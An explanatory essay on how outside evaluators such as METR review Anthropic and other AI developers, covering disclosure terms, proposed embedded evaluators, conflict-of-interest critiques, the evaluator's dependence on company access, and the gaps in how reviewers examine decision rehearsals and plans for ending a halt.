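Companies set the terms on which outsiders review them. For the February review, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information or veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact information but not veto publication. Its four-company exercise came close to this. The companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but "had no editorial control", according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

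Anthropic now promises better terms for the formal outside reviews described in its policy. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. They receive the risk report with only legally required redactions, and they comment on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. SaferAI had scored all twelve companies 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside findings, but Anthropic would presumably score higher today.

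These terms do not guarantee a review. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's trustees had the power to request one for the August report but had not used it. METR reviewed two sections anyway. The terms also do not let the public check the result. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to its first pilot risk report were justified on balance. For the November 2026 study of Anthropic's research pace, readers had to trust METR's account of much of the evidence.

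In September 2026 Amodei proposed a closer arrangement and committed Anthropic to it immediately. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. An embedded team could learn about a decision in time to influence it, which METR could not do with Opus 4.6.

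Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title question with an unqualified no. The first objection is about personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

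The financial objection is less direct. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Its recent funding also includes $10 million from a RAND program that had been financed by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

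These links do not show that anyone influenced METR's findings. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If the RAND money is part of that sum, it makes up about a seventh. Other evaluators may be more exposed to influence, since the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer money to some of their outside testers.

Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest are narrower than Gyges would like. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers and their superiors may not live with anyone at the company or have a family or romantic relationship with them. The rules allow friendship, a shared office and a donor's investments. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR could do this cheaply, and the result would be more persuasive than its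 own disclosure or a critic's suspicions.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. Its size matters more if METR is supposed to watch everything than if it is answering a specific question, such as the pace of Anthropic's research, which a small METR team was able to study.

### An evaluator the company can dismiss

The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement by withdrawing METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR's staff know this. An evaluator in that position may soften its criticism to keep its access, or lose access if it doesn't.

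METR has so far been willing to criticize Anthropic publicly, which is reassuring. In one review, it called Anthropic's reasoning inadequate, and Anthropic responded by giving it more access. In another review six months later, METR disputed how the company had described its own acceleration. But both times METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what either side would do if METR concluded that the risk was high and that Anthropic should hold back a valuable model.

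Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop Anthropic. The best reply is that Amodei also wants mandatory outside tests and a government able to block dangerous models, so he does not propose relying on voluntary access forever. Until such a law exists, embedded evaluators can give the public better information about how a company makes decisions, but they cannot replace a decision owner outside the company. The military equivalent is Joint Staff J7, which observes how headquarters work and reports what it finds. J7 has no command over them, but its existence does not depend on the permission of the commander it is observing.

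Anthropic could give its evaluators more of that security without waiting for Congress. It could publish the agreement, fix its length, and let the evaluators announce immediately if the company restricts their access or overrules a warning. If Anthropic then dismissed them, it would lose some of the trust it hoped to gain by inviting them.

Greater access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A team with inside access to a frontier developer would be a more attractive target, so the agreement should cover the team's own security.

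### What reviewers hardly examine

Bolton and Prescott want staffs to rehearse decisions, and a halt also needs a sequel. Outside reviewers pay little attention to either.

SaferAI's graders give some credit for rehearsal. NVIDIA scored 75% for emergency procedures because it promises "regular safety drills" to test its plans, though it tied for eighth of twelve overall. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% on the same criterion, partly for promising to develop procedures for pausing training. They graded these promises as written and did not check whether either company had held a drill. None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators concerns rehearsal. METR's attacks on monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI were real exercises, but they tested whether a safeguard would detect a problem, not what executives would do next.

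Reviewers pay even less attention to plans for resuming development. SaferAI's criterion on halting asks companies to hold development until their controls are sufficient, but in explaining the scores, the graders discuss how firmly each company promised to stop, not who would declare the controls sufficient or on what evidence. The Future of Life Institute noticed the same problem with a coordinated pause, which several AI companies said in 2026 they would support without defining "what would trigger a pause, what would lift it, and who would adjudicate". It made this point in its introduction and did not grade the companies on it.

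Anthropic's instructions to outside reviewers have the same gap. Anthropic asks them whether a risk report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. A reviewer could answer all four questions without learning whether Anthropic can withdraw a model within a day.

Reviewers could fill much of this gap by asking when the chief executive last took part in an exercise, how much time passed between the first warning and an order, and which document names the person who would end a halt. Embedded evaluators could attend the next exercise and publish the times. A competitor would learn very little from those figures about building a better model, so Anthropic would have less reason to redact them than it has to redact most of what METR has seen.
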